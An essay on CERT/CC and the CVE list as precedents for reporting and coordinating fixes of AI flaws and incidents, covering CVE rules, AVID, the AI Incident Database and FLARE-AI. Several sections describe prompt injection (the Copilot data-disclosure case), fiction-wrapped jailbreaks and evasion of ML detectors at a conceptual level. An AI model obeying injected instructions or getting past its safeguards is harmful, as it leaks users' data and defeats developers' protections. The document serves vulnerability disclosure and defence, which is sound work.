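# CVE and CERTs as precedents for AI incident reporting and response

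## What do CERT/CC and the CVE list do, and did they work?

The CERT Coordination Center (CERT/CC) is a team at Carnegie Mellon University in Pittsburgh that takes in reports of security problems in computer systems, helps the companies concerned to fix them, and warns the public. It dates from 1988 and was the first computer emergency response team, or CERT. Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE) is a public list, started in 1999 by the non-profit MITRE Corporation, that gives each publicly known security weakness in software one identifier. The 2014 bug that the press called Heartbleed, for instance, is CVE-2014-0160. People who want a system for reporting and handling failures of artificial intelligence often point to CERT/CC or CVE as a model, and sometimes run the two together. They do different work: CERT/CC is a staff that handles cases, and CVE is a list of names. (AI tools now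 also find many weaknesses in ordinary software. Those are software flaws like any others, and they are a separate matter from flaws in AI systems.)

A vulnerability is a weakness in a system that someone could exploit to break its security, whether or not anyone has. *The CERT Guide to Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure* (Householder, Wassermann and colleagues, 2017) defines it slightly more broadly, as a condition or behaviour that allows someone to violate a security policy, written or unwritten. An incident is an event that has caused harm, loss or a breach of policy. For example, a faulty login page is a vulnerability, and a thief getting through it and copying the customer records is an incident. CVE lists only vulnerabilities, while CERT/CC has dealt with both.

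Whoever finds a vulnerability has to decide whom to tell. Publishing it immediately warns users but also informs attackers. Telling only the supplier avoids informing attackers who haven't found the flaw themselves, but it also lets the supplier delay the fix. Coordinated disclosure is a compromise in which the finder first tells the supplier privately, and the vulnerability is published after a fix or a deadline.

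### The Morris worm and the founding of CERT/CC

On 2 November 1988 Robert Tappan Morris, a graduate student at Cornell, released a self-replicating program that spread through many of the defence and research computers on the early internet. The people who ran those machines got rid of it. According to the National Research Council's *Computers at Risk* (1991), an informal network of users and administrators managed the whole episode, and no organisation had that job. *CERT* (1990), a short magazine article from the Software Engineering Institute, the Carnegie Mellon institute that houses CERT/CC, concluded that site managers' greatest difficulty in an emergency is often communication between the affected sites rather than a technical problem.

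Six weeks after the worm, the Defense Department's research agency, DARPA, acted on that lesson. Much of what DARPA (1988) announced on 13 December was a network of technical experts, site managers, government officials, industry contacts, senior executives and investigators, whom a new centre could reach quickly. The agency reasoned that the internet ran on too many kinds of machine for any single organisation to keep the necessary expertise in-house, so the experts would stay where they were and the centre would coordinate them. The centre would also serve as a focal point for finding and repairing vulnerabilities, and as a prototype for teams in other communities. The announcement did not give the centre power to order a site off the network or to make a company repair its product.

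The Software Engineering Institute reported that by March 1990 CERT/CC answered calls around the clock and had more than 600 contacts in industry, government and research. Most of the incidents it dealt with came from lax password policies and from sites that had not applied available fixes. A coordinator could do little about these problems beyond repeatedly urging sites to fix them.

### How a disclosure case runs today

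The informal exchange of 1988 has since become a routine. In CERT/CC's own account, a case goes roughly like this:

1. Someone who has found a vulnerability reports it privately to CERT/CC and asks for help.
2. CERT/CC tries to verify the report and decides whether to take the case. It turns down some valid reports because the flaw is minor or because it lacks the time.
3. CERT/CC contacts the supplier and sets a publication date, typically 45 days off.
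4. If the supplier answers, the two work on a patch and, where they can, pass it privately to "downstream" companies that build the supplier's code into their own products. If the supplier never answers, CERT/CC tries to alert the downstream companies, sends the supplier a reminder and publishes anyway.
5. The supplier or CERT/CC assigns a CVE identifier. A week or two before the date, CERT/CC shows its draft notice to the supplier and the finder.
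6. On the day, CERT/CC publishes a Vulnerability Note, and the supplier and the finder usually put out advisories of their own. A record goes to the CVE list, and from there to the National Vulnerability Database (NVD), which the US standards institute NIST runs and which adds severity scores and other data.

The 45-day rule dates from the autumn of 2000, when CERT/CC first committed to publishing vulnerabilities whether or not a patch existed (Menke 2000, *CERT will publicize all new security vulnerabilities within 45 days*). The rule still stands. The 45 days run from the initial report in CERT/CC's *Vulnerability Disclosure Policy*, but from the first attempt to reach the supplier in the step-by-step account. This makes little difference if CERT/CC forwards reports promptly. CERT/CC publishes earlier if there is evidence that attackers are already using the flaw, and later if the fix requires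 changing a technical standard or the core of an operating system.

CERT/CC says large organisations already find 45 days a tough deadline, so a shorter one would not produce patches any sooner. But if the wait is indefinite, finders who see nothing happen feel driven to publish everything themselves to force the supplier to act. Other organisations set different deadlines. Google's bug-hunting team, Project Zero, gives suppliers 90 days, and Willis (2025) confirmed that it would keep this deadline.

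CERT/CC can exert pressure only by publishing, but that pressure can be strong. Householder and colleagues recall that in 2004 it caused a controversy by advising people to use a different browser from the most popular one at the time. A supplier can still ignore CERT/CC or dispute its assessment. If there is a dispute, CERT/CC posts the supplier's statement with the notice. The finder can also publish at any time. The arrangement works because most parties usually prefer to release a patch and a warning on the same day.

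### The naming problem behind CVE

MITRE got the idea for a common list from a problem in its own offices. Its security staff had bought scanners and intrusion detectors from several vendors and wanted to combine the results in one database, but the products' catalogues of vulnerabilities did not match.

*Towards a Common Enumeration of Vulnerabilities* (Mann and Christey, 1999) uses the Network File System (NFS), which lets one computer use files stored on another, to show how hard it was to match vulnerabilities across sources. One scanner, CyberCop, ran 13 checks for NFS problems, all of which referred to the same 6 CERT advisories. A search of the X-Force database returned 20 entries, and a search of another source, INFILSEC, returned 4. Nobody could tell from these counts how many NFS vulnerabilities there were. Even a single flaw was hard to track. One found in 1991 let intruders in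 by guessing the "handles" that NFS uses to refer to files. X-Force called it "nfs-guess", CyberCop called it "NFS file handle guessing check", and the CERT advisories listed it with other flaws under the title "SunOS NFS Jumbo and fsirand Patches". An expert had to read all three descriptions to establish that they covered the same flaw.

Translating directly between N vulnerability databases takes one table for every pair, or N(N − 1)/2 tables. Twenty databases would need 190 tables, and adding a twenty-first would take 20 more. With a central list, each database needs only one table linking it to the list, so twenty databases need 20 tables and a twenty-first adds one. *The Development of a Common Enumeration of Vulnerabilities and Exposures* (Baker, Christey and colleagues, 1999) describes this difference as mappings on the order of N² versus N.

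These links are enough to match entries across catalogues. For example, if the central list has an entry for NFS handle guessing, CyberCop's check 7009 and X-Force's entry 77 both equal it, so they describe the same flaw, and nobody has to compare CyberCop with X-Force directly. The CERT advisory "subsumes" the entry, in Mann and Christey's term, because it also covers other flaws. Matching through the central list loses some precision, because two catalogues might divide up a problem in the same unusual way and the central entry would obscure that similarity. Mann and Christey accepted the loss on the grounds that the only alternative was to maintain a table for every pair of catalogues, and nobody was doing so.

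### Why the list is so bare

An entry in the original CVE had only a name and a short description. The name was a number that included a year and did not indicate severity. The description had to be just detailed enough for an expert to tell one flaw from another. System administrators had to look elsewhere to find out what to do about a flaw.

CVE deliberately gave databases only a common name for each vulnerability. MITRE had tried to record which operating system each vulnerability affected. Listing every version and patch level proved unworkable because nobody had the information, and a choice of Unix, Microsoft, Macintosh or "other" was too coarse. Mann and Christey doubted that a whole industry would settle a question that one organisation could not settle for itself, and every further field would have added something to disagree about. A common name let each database link to the others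 while still describing vulnerabilities in its own way.

CVE's founders refused to build a taxonomy for the same reason. They compared their work to chemistry, where Lavoisier and his colleagues listed the 33 known elements in 1787. Chemists needed those names long before Mendeleev organized the elements into the periodic table in 1869. In 1999, security researchers had several competing classifications and hadn't agreed on one, and MITRE wanted its tools to work together that year.

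Baker and colleagues acknowledged that keeping the list bare, without categories, made it much less useful on its own. It also didn't end every argument, because people still had to agree on what counted as a vulnerability. Many organisations ran the "finger" service, which tells outsiders who is logged in, and saw no problem with it, while others considered it a serious breach of their policy. The word "exposure" was added to the list's name to cover such cases, where something is not a vulnerability in itself but could help an attacker reach one. Default passwords raised a different problem, because there were dozens if not hundreds of well-known accounts without a password, and giving each its own number would have swamped the list.

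Mann and Christey wanted a consortium or a neutral party to run the CVE list, because information about vulnerabilities was commercial property and the most complete databases were under copyright. The job went to an editorial board, with members from security companies such as ISS and Bindview, from Cisco and IBM, from universities, from the Bugtraq mailing list and from CERT/CC. A "Candidate Naming Authority" first gave a new vulnerability a provisional number, such as CAN-1999-0345. Board members then discussed it by email and voted. The moderator, Steven Christey, posted an interim decision, left a few days for objections, and made it final.

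Baker and colleagues listed the narrow scope first among their lessons learned. They also recommended a formal procedure with more options than yes and no, and as broad a membership as possible, because a list drawn up by one person would never have won acceptance. Critics feared that voting would be slow. Provisional numbers addressed this by letting people discuss a flaw while the board was still deciding.

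MITRE's draft of the CVE list had 663 vulnerabilities in April 1999. CVE's *History* records 321 at the public launch that September. Vetting is the most likely reason for the drop, though neither source explains it. The board dealt with the uncontroversial entries first and was still working through the hard ones in September.

A board voting on every entry could not have kept up for long. The abbreviation CNA now stands for CVE Numbering Authority, an organisation authorised to assign CVE identifiers within an agreed scope, typically a software company for its own products. By 2018, CNAs around the world assigned the identifiers for all new entries, and the list had passed 100,000 entries. CERT/CC is also a CNA, and assigns identifiers mainly when no affected supplier can or will do so.

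The 1999 draft also made it easier to compare sources of vulnerability information. MITRE matched several sources against the draft's 663 entries. Two security tools covered 41% and 30% of them, CERT's advisories 14%, and a hacker website 7%. The 14% is not a fair measure of CERT/CC's work. A vulnerability list should be complete, but CERT/CC issued advisories only for widespread or high-risk flaws, because warning about every flaw would have made its warnings less useful. MITRE had also compiled the draft largely from the catalogues of security tools, which favoured the tools in the comparison. The draft had gaps too, since 93 of the 197 items in CERT's advisories had no counterpart in it.

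### Evidence of effect

CVE achieved its founders' goal of getting everyone to use the same names for vulnerabilities. According to CVE, 29 organisations had declared 43 products compatible with the list by December 2000. NIST recommended the list to US agencies in 2002, and in 2004 the Defense Information Systems Agency began to require products that used it. This is evidence of adoption, but it doesn't establish whether shared names reduced the number of break-ins.

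The early record doesn't show whether CERT/CC worked as an emergency service. By 1991 the Department of Energy and others had already set up similar teams, but the National Research Council pointed out that none had yet faced an emergency on the scale of the worm that prompted CERT/CC's creation.

Researchers have looked much more closely at whether disclosure makes suppliers fix flaws faster. The central study is *An Empirical Analysis of Software Vendors' Patch Release Behavior* (2010), by Ashish Arora, Ramayya Krishnan, Rahul Telang and Yubao Yang. It used records from CERT/CC and SecurityFocus, a website that published vulnerabilities, to estimate how the rate of patching changed once a flaw became public. The chance that an unpatched flaw would be patched at any given moment rose by nearly two and a half times after disclosure. Suppliers were also slower to respond to flaws published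 by someone other than CERT/CC, which suggests that CERT/CC's reputation had some influence on them.

The result from Arora, Krishnan, Telang and Yang is less secure than it looks. A blog post, Shape of Code's *Does public disclosure of vulnerabilities improve vendor response?* (2016), reanalysed the data, which cover 2001 to 2003, and found that in the raw figures publicly disclosed flaws took longer to patch than privately disclosed ones. The suggested explanation is that finders report the most dangerous flaws to suppliers privately, and suppliers patch those faster. After adjusting for severity and other factors, the post concludes that patches took about 35% longer under private disclosure, with most of the difference among minor flaws. But this conclusion seems to have the direction backwards. The adjustment uses a Cox model, which estimates how quickly an event arrives, in this case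 the patch, so a positive coefficient for private disclosure means a faster patch. At average severity, the printed equation implies that privately disclosed flaws were patched faster in 2001 and 2002 and slower only in 2003. The model also fits poorly (an R² of 0.148). None of this overturns the original result, but it shows how much the answer depends on separating the effect of publicity from the kind of flaw that gets published.

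The evidence on deadlines is more encouraging, though much of it comes from the organisations that set them. *Are Vulnerability Disclosure Deadlines Justified?* (McQueen, Wright and Wellman, 2011) compared deadlines of 45 to 182 days. It found strong evidence that the longest, set by a vulnerability-buying programme called the Zero Day Initiative, sped up patches, and indirect evidence that 45 or 60 days might be impractical. CERT/CC's own deadline is 45 days. The Zero Day Initiative later cut its deadline to 120 days, and credits the change with helping to shorten repair times further (*New Disclosure Timelines for Bugs from Faulty Patches*). Schoen (2022) reported that only one Project Zero bug overran its deadline in 2021, although 14% needed the extra grace period. Suppliers can evidently meet such deadlines, but we don't know how long they would have taken without them.

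Arora, Forman and colleagues (2010) found in *Competition and patching of security vulnerabilities* that when several companies share a flaw, the presence of the others also affects how long each takes to patch it, even if they do not compete in the same market. A coordinator may therefore help by contacting every affected company, as well as by setting a deadline.

Publicity can also do harm. Mitra and Ransbotham (2015), in *Information Disclosure and the Diffusion of Information Security Attacks*, compared attacks on flaws that finders had published outright with attacks on flaws they had disclosed in a limited way. They used 2.4 billion alerts from intrusion detectors at 960 firms, according to their post for the LSE Business Review. Full disclosure brought the first attack sooner and spread attacks to more targets, while the total volume stayed about the same. Attacks on fully disclosed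 flaws also ended sooner, which they take as a sign that defenders had put protections in place earlier. On these figures, full disclosure mostly makes attacks happen earlier, which hurts anyone who is slow to patch.

Fixes for known vulnerabilities are often slow to arrive. *Detecting Protracted Vulnerabilities in Open Source Projects* (2026) reviews earlier studies, including one of 3,094 vulnerabilities that found 26.4% still unpatched 30 days after disclosure. Another, of 1,396 reports on Python packages, found that 40.86% of the flaws were fixed only after they became public, with a median delay of two months. Patches must also be installed before they protect anyone. *CVEs With a CVSS Score Greater Than or Equal to 9* (2026), which covers the most severe flaws on the list, found that the average time from reserving an identifier to publishing the entry had fallen to about 33 days in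 2024, but the median time to remediation was 1,668 days, or more than four and a half years. The remediation figure is high enough to warrant some caution, but the Software Engineering Institute made the same basic complaint in 1990, that sites were leaving known fixes unapplied.

A better answer to whether CERT/CC and the CVE list worked would require better records. A full history of one vulnerability has up to nine dates, from the day the flaw entered the code to the day a user installed the fix, including the day the supplier first heard of it. *Exploited Before It Was Fixed?* (2026) describes a framework for measuring the delays between these dates. According to the framework, suppliers and coordinators seldom publish the dates, and its designers had to illustrate it with vulnerabilities whose dates they knew first-hand.

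## Can AI flaws and incidents be catalogued as CVE catalogues software vulnerabilities?

CVE already lists vulnerabilities in products that contain AI, and most are easy to catalogue. Flaws in a model's behaviour are harder, because nobody has settled when two misbehaviours count as the same flaw. Incidents fit CVE's format least well, because they are events and CVE lists vulnerabilities.

An AI flaw is any condition or behaviour of an AI system that allows a breach of its safety, security or other policies. The term is broader than "vulnerability". For example, a hiring tool that marks down women has a flaw even if no attacker could use it to break into anything.

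### Vulnerabilities in products that contain AI

Many flaws in AI software are ordinary programming errors. CVE-2018-10055, for example, is a memory-handling mistake in TensorFlow, a software library for building AI models. In *On managing vulnerabilities in AI/ML systems*, a paper from CERT/CC and its parent institute, Spring, Galyardt and colleagues (2020) saw no problem in handling such mistakes like other software vulnerabilities.

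The CVE Program's current rules for CNAs, *CVE Numbering Authority (CNA) Operational Rules* (2026), took effect on 25 August 2026. They define a vulnerability as an instance of one or more weaknesses in a product that someone can exploit to damage confidentiality, integrity or availability. They add CERT/CC's broader test, whether someone could violate a security policy. A CNA may not decide a case solely because the product is AI. A CNA should not assign identifiers for products that were never publicly available, which excludes models that a company uses only in-house.

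Two problems get separate CVE identifiers if a supplier could fix one without fixing the other. If the CNA can't tell, it should assign just one. Products that share the vulnerable code share an identifier, and affected products that don't share it should each get their own. When the flaw is in a common design, such as a communication protocol, a single identifier covers all products built on it if the design can't be used securely. If it can, each product that uses it insecurely gets its own identifier.

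Most people use AI through hosted services, where the supplier runs the software and the customer has nothing to patch. CVE's rules allow identifiers for flaws in these services too, and the record carries a special tag if the product exists only in hosted form. But every identifier requires a public disclosure, and the rules recommend disclosure without requiring it, mainly where a flaw could do significant harm or where someone other than the supplier needs to act. A supplier can therefore fix a minor vulnerability in its chatbot without it ever appearing on the list. Some suppliers disclose more than the rules recommend. According to the CVE Program's *CVE Board Meeting Notes* (2024) for 11 December, Microsoft had started an initiative that June to publish CVEs for cloud flaws that require no action from users, and Google had followed.

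Products that detect attacks have caused more argument. Attackers could collect the scores that Proofpoint's email filter gave to many emails, train a copycat model on them, and use the copy to work out how to get past the original. This flaw received the identifier CVE-2019-20634. The security firm Skylight Cyber found a way to get malicious files past Cylance's malware detector, which also relied on machine learning. CERT/CC published a Vulnerability Note about that flaw, but it did not receive a CVE identifier. *Coordinated Flaw Disclosure for AI* (Cattell, Ghosh and Kaffee, 2024) cites the two cases as a sign that the existing system has no settled practice for flaws of this kind.

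The current rules offer a test, although it doesn't apply retroactively. Getting past an "inherently imperfect" detector should not count as a vulnerability unless the detection technique is fundamentally ineffective or its implementation has a specific vulnerability. Proofpoint's product exposed its scores, and the mitigation was to limit that information, so there was something specific to fix. A CNA could reasonably decide either way on the Cylance finding, since a trick that works on a wide range of malicious files might show that a detector is fundamentally ineffective.

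CVE-2025-32711 was a much easier case. It covers a prompt-injection flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, the AI assistant in Microsoft's office software. In prompt injection, an attacker plants instructions in text that the AI will read, such as an email, and the AI follows them. In this case, the instructions could make Copilot disclose a user's data to an outsider. That is a clear breach of confidentiality in a named product, and Microsoft acknowledged it. Under the rules, other CNAs should normally accept a supplier's finding that its product has a vulnerability.

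To help CNAs with these judgements, the CVE Program formed an AI Working Group in August 2024. That December a board member warned that without clear limits, outside organisations might end up deciding what CVE covers in AI. The group then asked people which cases deserved an identifier, and the CVE Program's *CVE Board Meeting Notes* (2025) for 22 January call the results "surprisingly mixed". By October the group had drafted a playbook on prompt injection and on bugs in the loading of model files. The CVE Program's *CVE Board Meeting Minutes* (2025) record the group stressing that most issues arise in the applications of AI models and not in the models. The board was still discussing whether to publish the playbook as a white paper or a blog post.

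*No CVE, No Problem*, a blog post by the security company Zafran, describes an early conclusion of the group about prompt injection. An injection that only gets past a model's safeguards is considered a bypass of imperfect detection and generally gets no CVE identifier, while one that opens a classic security hole, as in the Copilot case, can get one.

### Do models themselves have vulnerabilities?

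The chipmaker NVIDIA would almost never give a model a CVE identifier. Its *Why CVEs Belong in Frameworks and Apps, Not AI Models* compares a model to a database. If a website passes a visitor's text straight to its database, an attacker can extract the contents bit by bit, but the fault lies with the website because the database is working as designed. On this view, a jailbreak (a prompt that gets a model to produce what its developer trained it to refuse) also exploits normal operation, and the application around the model should have blocked it. NVIDIA adds that all models are open to these attacks, so an identifier for one model would give its users no information they could act on. It makes an exception for a model that someone deliberately poisoned during training, because people can track the tampered file as a distinct object.

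The second point is stronger than the first, because a program with a memory bug also runs exactly as its code dictates, and people still attribute the bug to the program. NVIDIA also relies on the first half of CVE's definition. The second half, about violating a security policy, could well cover a model whose supplier promises that it will refuse certain requests. Suppliers also sometimes repair the model. Spring and colleagues cite CVE-2019-8760, a flaw in Face ID that Apple fixed by "improving Face ID machine learning models".

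If AI models can have vulnerabilities, a catalogue needs a rule for counting them. Suppose a researcher finds that wrapping a forbidden request in fiction jailbreaks four companies' models, and a script then writes 10,000 prompts that use this technique. The catalogue could create one record for the technique, four records (one for each company), or 10,000 records (one for each prompt).

Ten thousand is the easiest answer to reject, because all the prompts exploit the same weakness. Each is separately fixable only in the literal sense that a supplier could block it with a filter. MITRE had a smaller version of this problem in 1999 with default passwords, which would have swamped the list if each had received its own entry.

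The most natural reading of the CNA rules gives four. The companies trained their models separately, so the models don't share the numerical "weights" that determine their behaviour, and each company would have to fix its own model. But if two of the companies had adapted the same open model and inherited the weakness from it, those two would arguably share the vulnerable code, and the answer would be three.

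There is also a case for a single CVE record. CERT/CC published a note, VU#425163, warning that attackers can force errors in any classifier trained by gradient descent, the standard way of training neural networks. Spring and colleagues applied the 2020 CVE rules and concluded that this flaw needed only one identifier. There was no known way to train securely with gradient descent, so the provision for flaws in a common design applied. The CVE Program has kept that provision. If no known method of training a language model resists the fiction trick, then by the same reasoning one record would cover all four models and every other language model.

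Such a record would not be much use. When Spring and colleagues tried to rate VU#425163 on CVSS, the standard severity scale, it scored the maximum of 10.0, because the worst case for a method used everywhere includes crashing a car. Several CERT/CC analysts thought the note didn't belong in CVE. Nobody owns gradient descent, and many organisations have to promptly fix anything with a CVE identifier, which they couldn't do here. These analysts preferred an entry in the Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE), a companion list of kinds of weakness. CWE has since added an entry for prompt injection, *Improper Neutralization of Input Used for LLM Prompting*. Under this approach, the jailbreak would be listed as an example of a category of weakness and would not get a CVE record.

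Even if people agreed that the answer was four, the number would grow. Spring and colleagues discuss a real T-shirt whose printed pattern hid the wearer from two widely used image detectors. They named two vulnerable models because those were the two they knew, but developers had published many other versions, and tracking them all would have taken a lot of work. They still guessed that identifiers for trained models would number no more than several hundred a year, compared with about 20,000 CVEs assigned in 2019. They wrote before chatbots were widely used, so the guess is probably far too low now.

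Partial fixes also make CVE counts unreliable. Suppose a supplier retrains its model and 9,900 of the 10,000 prompts stop working. Under the current rules, a CNA may treat what remains as a new vulnerability with a new identifier, or keep the old one. After a dozen partial fixes, one supplier could have 13 records and another with the same history could have one. The difference in their CVE counts would reflect only their filing habits.

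### The case for a separate process

Cattell, Ghosh and Kaffee propose a parallel system, Coordinated Flaw Disclosure, rather than extending CVE to cover all this. They give two main reasons.

One difficulty is that many AI flaws are statistical. Everyone expects a spam filter to miss some emails, so a report of one missed email is nearly useless, and even thousands might lead only to a small update to the training data. A method that reliably gets spam through, however, is worth reporting. A single failure is unacceptable in some systems, while in others it takes an enormous number of cases to establish that anything is wrong. A jailbreak technique might also work 80% of the time on one model and 0.1% of the time on another, and CVE's yes-or-no entries can't record that difference.

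Their other reason is that many serious complaints about AI have nothing to do with security. Suppose an auditor has certified a model as unbiased, and someone then finds that it is unfair to a group the auditor never examined. The people affected need to know, but no attacker is involved. Such reports are also hard to judge. The person complaining may have picked unrepresentative examples, and the supplier may dismiss a valid complaint by citing internal statistics that outsiders can't check.

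Cattell and colleagues define a flaw as unexpected behaviour outside the model's stated intent and scope. Suppliers would state the intent and scope in an extended "model card", a standard document describing a model. An automated process would check whether a reported problem can be reproduced, and an independent panel would settle disputes. A supplier could reduce the number of problems that count as flaws by writing a vague card, so the scope would expand to include common uses that the supplier hadn't foreseen. That gives the panel a lot of responsibility, because it would have to decide what a model is for as well as whether it failed.

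One reply is that a catalogue can start without any of this machinery. AI researchers have not agreed on how to classify harms, but CVE's founders deliberately did without a taxonomy, and CWE's classification of weaknesses came years later. Cattell and colleagues themselves see CWE's history as a hopeful precedent. People can also sort a list after it is compiled. Maugeri (2025), for example, used AI agents in *AI-related Vulnerabilities within CVEs* to separate attacks on AI from supply-chain flaws and from entries unrelated to AI.

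I think the reply is right about taxonomy, but it doesn't dispose of the counting problem.

Even a bare list requires agreement on when two entries describe the same problem. In software, people can usually tell from the fix, but that often doesn't work for a model's behaviour.

The AI Vulnerability Database (AVID), run by the non-profit AI Risk and Vulnerability Alliance, is a working attempt at such a catalogue. It covers ethical and performance failures as well as security, and unlike CVE, it has had a taxonomy from early on. AVID records a general way of failing as a "vulnerability" and each piece of evidence for it as a "report". It could record the jailbreak as one vulnerability with four reports, so it wouldn't have to choose between one entry and four.

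AVID had more than 1,500 entries in July 2026, according to the 2026 version of *Practice-Informed, Practice-Ready* by Bieringer, McGregor and colleagues. One entry concerns bypassing a malware detector, a kind of finding that did not receive a CVE identifier in Cylance's case. But AVID draws its entries from research papers and the media. CVE identifiers became widely used because suppliers assigned them and government buyers asked for them, and AVID has no comparable support.

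### Why incidents need a different record

A vulnerability is the same in every copy of a product, so a CVE record needs only a number and a short description to be useful to everyone who runs it. An incident happens at a particular time to particular people, so its record would also need to include who was harmed, how badly, and what the system was being used for. Testers can confirm a vulnerability by reproducing it, but nobody can rerun an incident, so its record depends on accounts that may be incomplete or wrong. Some incidents involve no vulnerability, as when a self-driving car misjudges a junction without interference from an attacker.

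The AI Incident Database, a public collection run by the non-profit Responsible AI Collaborative, counts an event as an incident if someone alleges that an AI system was involved in harm, or near harm, to people, property or the environment. Its editors group all news reports about one event under one incident number. They class a risk that has not yet led to an event separately, as an "issue". In 2022 they added "variants", for cases with the same cause, the same system and similar harm as a listed incident. If thousands of people used the fiction trick to get the same dangerous instructions out of one model, the database could hold one incident with many variants.

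These rules greatly affect the totals. Bieringer and colleagues list over 1,500 entries for the AI Incident Database in July 2026 and over 16,600 for the AI Incidents Monitor of the OECD, an intergovernmental body. Neither figure is a count of all the times AI has gone wrong. Most of the nine collections they compare rely on published sources such as news stories, so they are likely to miss incidents that no journalist hears about.

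Bieringer and colleagues propose keeping vulnerabilities and incidents in separate, linked records. The vulnerability record describes the model, its version and intended use, the origins of its data, weights and code, and the attack. The incident record describes what the system was actually doing, which defences were in place, what the attacker wanted and what harm followed. Any number of vulnerability records can link to any number of incident records. For example, if thieves use one prompt-injection flaw to steal from three companies, one vulnerability record links to three incident records. If one of the thefts also depended on an ordinary software bug, that incident record links to two vulnerability records.

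The scheme is narrower than the AI Incident Database because it covers only security incidents, where an attacker has affected the confidentiality, integrity or availability of an AI system and harm has followed. This excludes the biased hiring tool. The scheme doesn't yet handle AI agents, which act on a user's behalf, though an extension is under way. Early reviewers found it bureaucratic, and Bieringer and colleagues accept that some users will fill in only part of it.

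The scheme's designers tested it on a small scale. Three of them independently tagged the same five incidents, and their tags overlapped by 0.71 on average, where 1 means identical. They disagreed most about harm, but also about whether an incident could happen to other systems, which is what an outsider reading the record would want to know. ChatGPT's overlap with the human taggers was only about 0.55. Five incidents tagged by the scheme's designers are weak evidence that other people would use it consistently. The scheme may get a larger trial, because the European standards body ETSI chose it in late 2025 as the basis for a reporting standard.

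### The 2024 US bills

Two bills in the US Congress would have settled some of this by law. Dempsey and Grotto had already argued in *Vulnerability Disclosure and Management for AI/ML Systems* that federal cybersecurity programmes should expressly address the weaknesses of AI. The Secure Artificial Intelligence Act, which Senators Mark Warner and Thom Tillis introduced in May 2024, would have had NIST update the NVD, and had CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, update CVE or create a new process for AI vulnerabilities. It also provided for a separate public database of AI incidents. The AI Incident Reporting and Security Enhancement Act, a House bill from that September, would have had NIST add AI vulnerabilities to the NVD. Both bills lapsed when that Congress ended in January 2025.

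The loss was small for security vulnerabilities. The CNA rules dated 8 May 2024, the same month as the Senate bill, already prohibited turning a case away merely because it involves AI. The loss of the incident database was greater, because CVE has no equivalent that could be expanded to replace it.

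## Who should receive AI reports, coordinate fixes and warn others?

No single organisation does all three jobs for AI. Developers, CERT/CC, government agencies and public databases each accept some reports, and the person who finds a problem usually has to work out which of them to tell. CERT/CC has begun to coordinate fixes for AI flaws that affect several companies. It is less clear who should handle incidents, because the law requires serious ones to be reported to regulators, whose job doesn't include passing technical warnings to other developers.

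### Finding the right form

The researcher from the previous section, who found that wrapping a forbidden request in fiction jailbreaks four companies' models, may have several places to report it. *FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu et al., 2026) compared 12 systems that accept reports about AI, including those of Anthropic, Google, OpenAI, CERT/CC, CISA and the AI Incident Database. Their forms range from 7 to 53 fields. Only 3 of the 12 let the reporter stay anonymous, while 9 allow public disclosure and 8 coordinate with other organisations.

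The researcher would have to fill in a different form for each company, and might first have to work out whether the company accepts that kind of report. Google sorts prompt attacks into four categories and accepts only three of them through its vulnerability programme. Reporting to one company also does little to help the other three. Longpre and colleagues found little evidence that developers share reports with competitors, even when the competitors' models could plausibly have the same weakness. Many of the AI researchers they spoke to didn't know the developers' reporting channels existed.

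Smaller companies often have no public channel for reporting vulnerabilities. *Measuring the Vulnerability Disclosure Policies of AI Vendors* (Piao, Li and Woods, 2025) checked 264 companies that the market-research firm Gartner lists as selling AI products. It found that 36% had no such channel and only 18% mentioned AI in their policies. Only 8% of the companies that build the underlying models had no channel, and about half mentioned AI. Among data-science and machine-learning platforms, 68% had no channel.

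A company with a reporting channel may still reject a report of the fiction jailbreak. Policies accepted reports of model extraction (copying a model by studying its answers) 90% of the time and prompt injection 71% of the time, but jailbreaks only 27% and hallucinations 17%. Piao and colleagues also looked at 320 entries in the AI Incident Database involving the companies whose policies mention AI. Most concerned harmful or unsafe content, which these policies often exclude. The true mismatch between policies and incidents may be smaller, because the database relies heavily on news stories and journalists can see an offensive answer more easily than a stolen model.

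### One report, many recipients

Longpre and colleagues built FLARE-AI, an open-source reporting website, so that researchers wouldn't have to fill out repeated forms. It begins with three yes-or-no questions about whether the flaw has already caused harm, whether someone with bad intent could use it, and whether it involves child sexual abuse material. The first two answers determine which questions come next. If the answer to the third is yes, the site stops the normal submission and directs the reporter to the proper authorities, because possessing the evidence can itself be a crime.

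FLARE-AI requires reporters to fill in only 6 fields, though they can fill in up to 30. It turns the answers into a standard file that other organisations' software can read. Reporters can download the file and send it privately, or choose recipients from dozens of developers, agencies, databases and coordinators. If the report names a particular model, the software adds the relevant developer and coordinators to the list of recipients. FLARE-AI doesn't store the reports centrally, which makes it a less attractive target for anyone looking for unfixed flaws.

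Nobody has yet measured whether FLARE-AI leads to more reports or faster fixes. Its designers consulted 49 experts from 32 organisations and had security researchers try early versions on real flaws they had found. Those trials were a good way to find confusing questions, but people who volunteer to test a reporting form are probably keener to report flaws than most.

*In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (Longpre, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) proposed an AI disclosure coordination center to route reports to everyone with a stake in a flaw. FLARE-AI automates that routing. But when four companies receive the same report, they still have to agree on when to publish, and someone has to find out who else is affected. FLARE-AI leaves those tasks to whichever coordinator receives the report.

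CERT/CC can coordinate the response to AI reports. A FLARE-AI report can go straight into VINCE, CERT/CC's case management platform, according to Carnegie Mellon University's *CMU Researchers Help Close a Critical Security Gap Across AI Platforms*. CERT/CC staff then review it with the AI Security Incident Response Team, which the university's Software Engineering Institute set up in 2023. If the case merits it, they arrange disclosure with the affected developers and with companies that build on their models, and can issue CVE identifiers. The team's leader, Lauren McIlvenny, points out that someone who reports a problem in one system isn't checking whether other suppliers' systems have it too.

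CERT/CC had already handled some AI cases this way. In January 2024 it published a note on LeftoverLocals, a flaw in several makers' graphics chips that let one program read data another had left in memory, including a chatbot's answers. The makers were known and each had something to fix, so the ordinary disclosure process suited the case well. *Lessons Learned in Coordinated Disclosure for Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning Systems* (Householder, Sarvepalli and colleagues, 2024) draws on such experience and adapts the existing process to AI instead of inventing a new one.

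That approach would be harder to apply to the fiction jailbreak. CERT/CC can contact all four companies and set a date, but it can't make a company treat a jailbreak as a flaw. CERT/CC's reporting form also covers only vulnerabilities. Someone who finds that a hiring tool marks down women can submit the case to the AI Incident Database, which will record it but won't negotiate a fix with the supplier.

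### What counts as a fix

A software supplier usually fixes a vulnerability by changing the faulty code and issuing a patch. An AI model learns what to refuse through training, so when it fails to refuse, there is no faulty line of code to change. The developer can retrain the model, but this takes time and may correct its response to only some of the prompts it should have refused. Retraining can also change the model's behavior elsewhere, so the developer must test it again.

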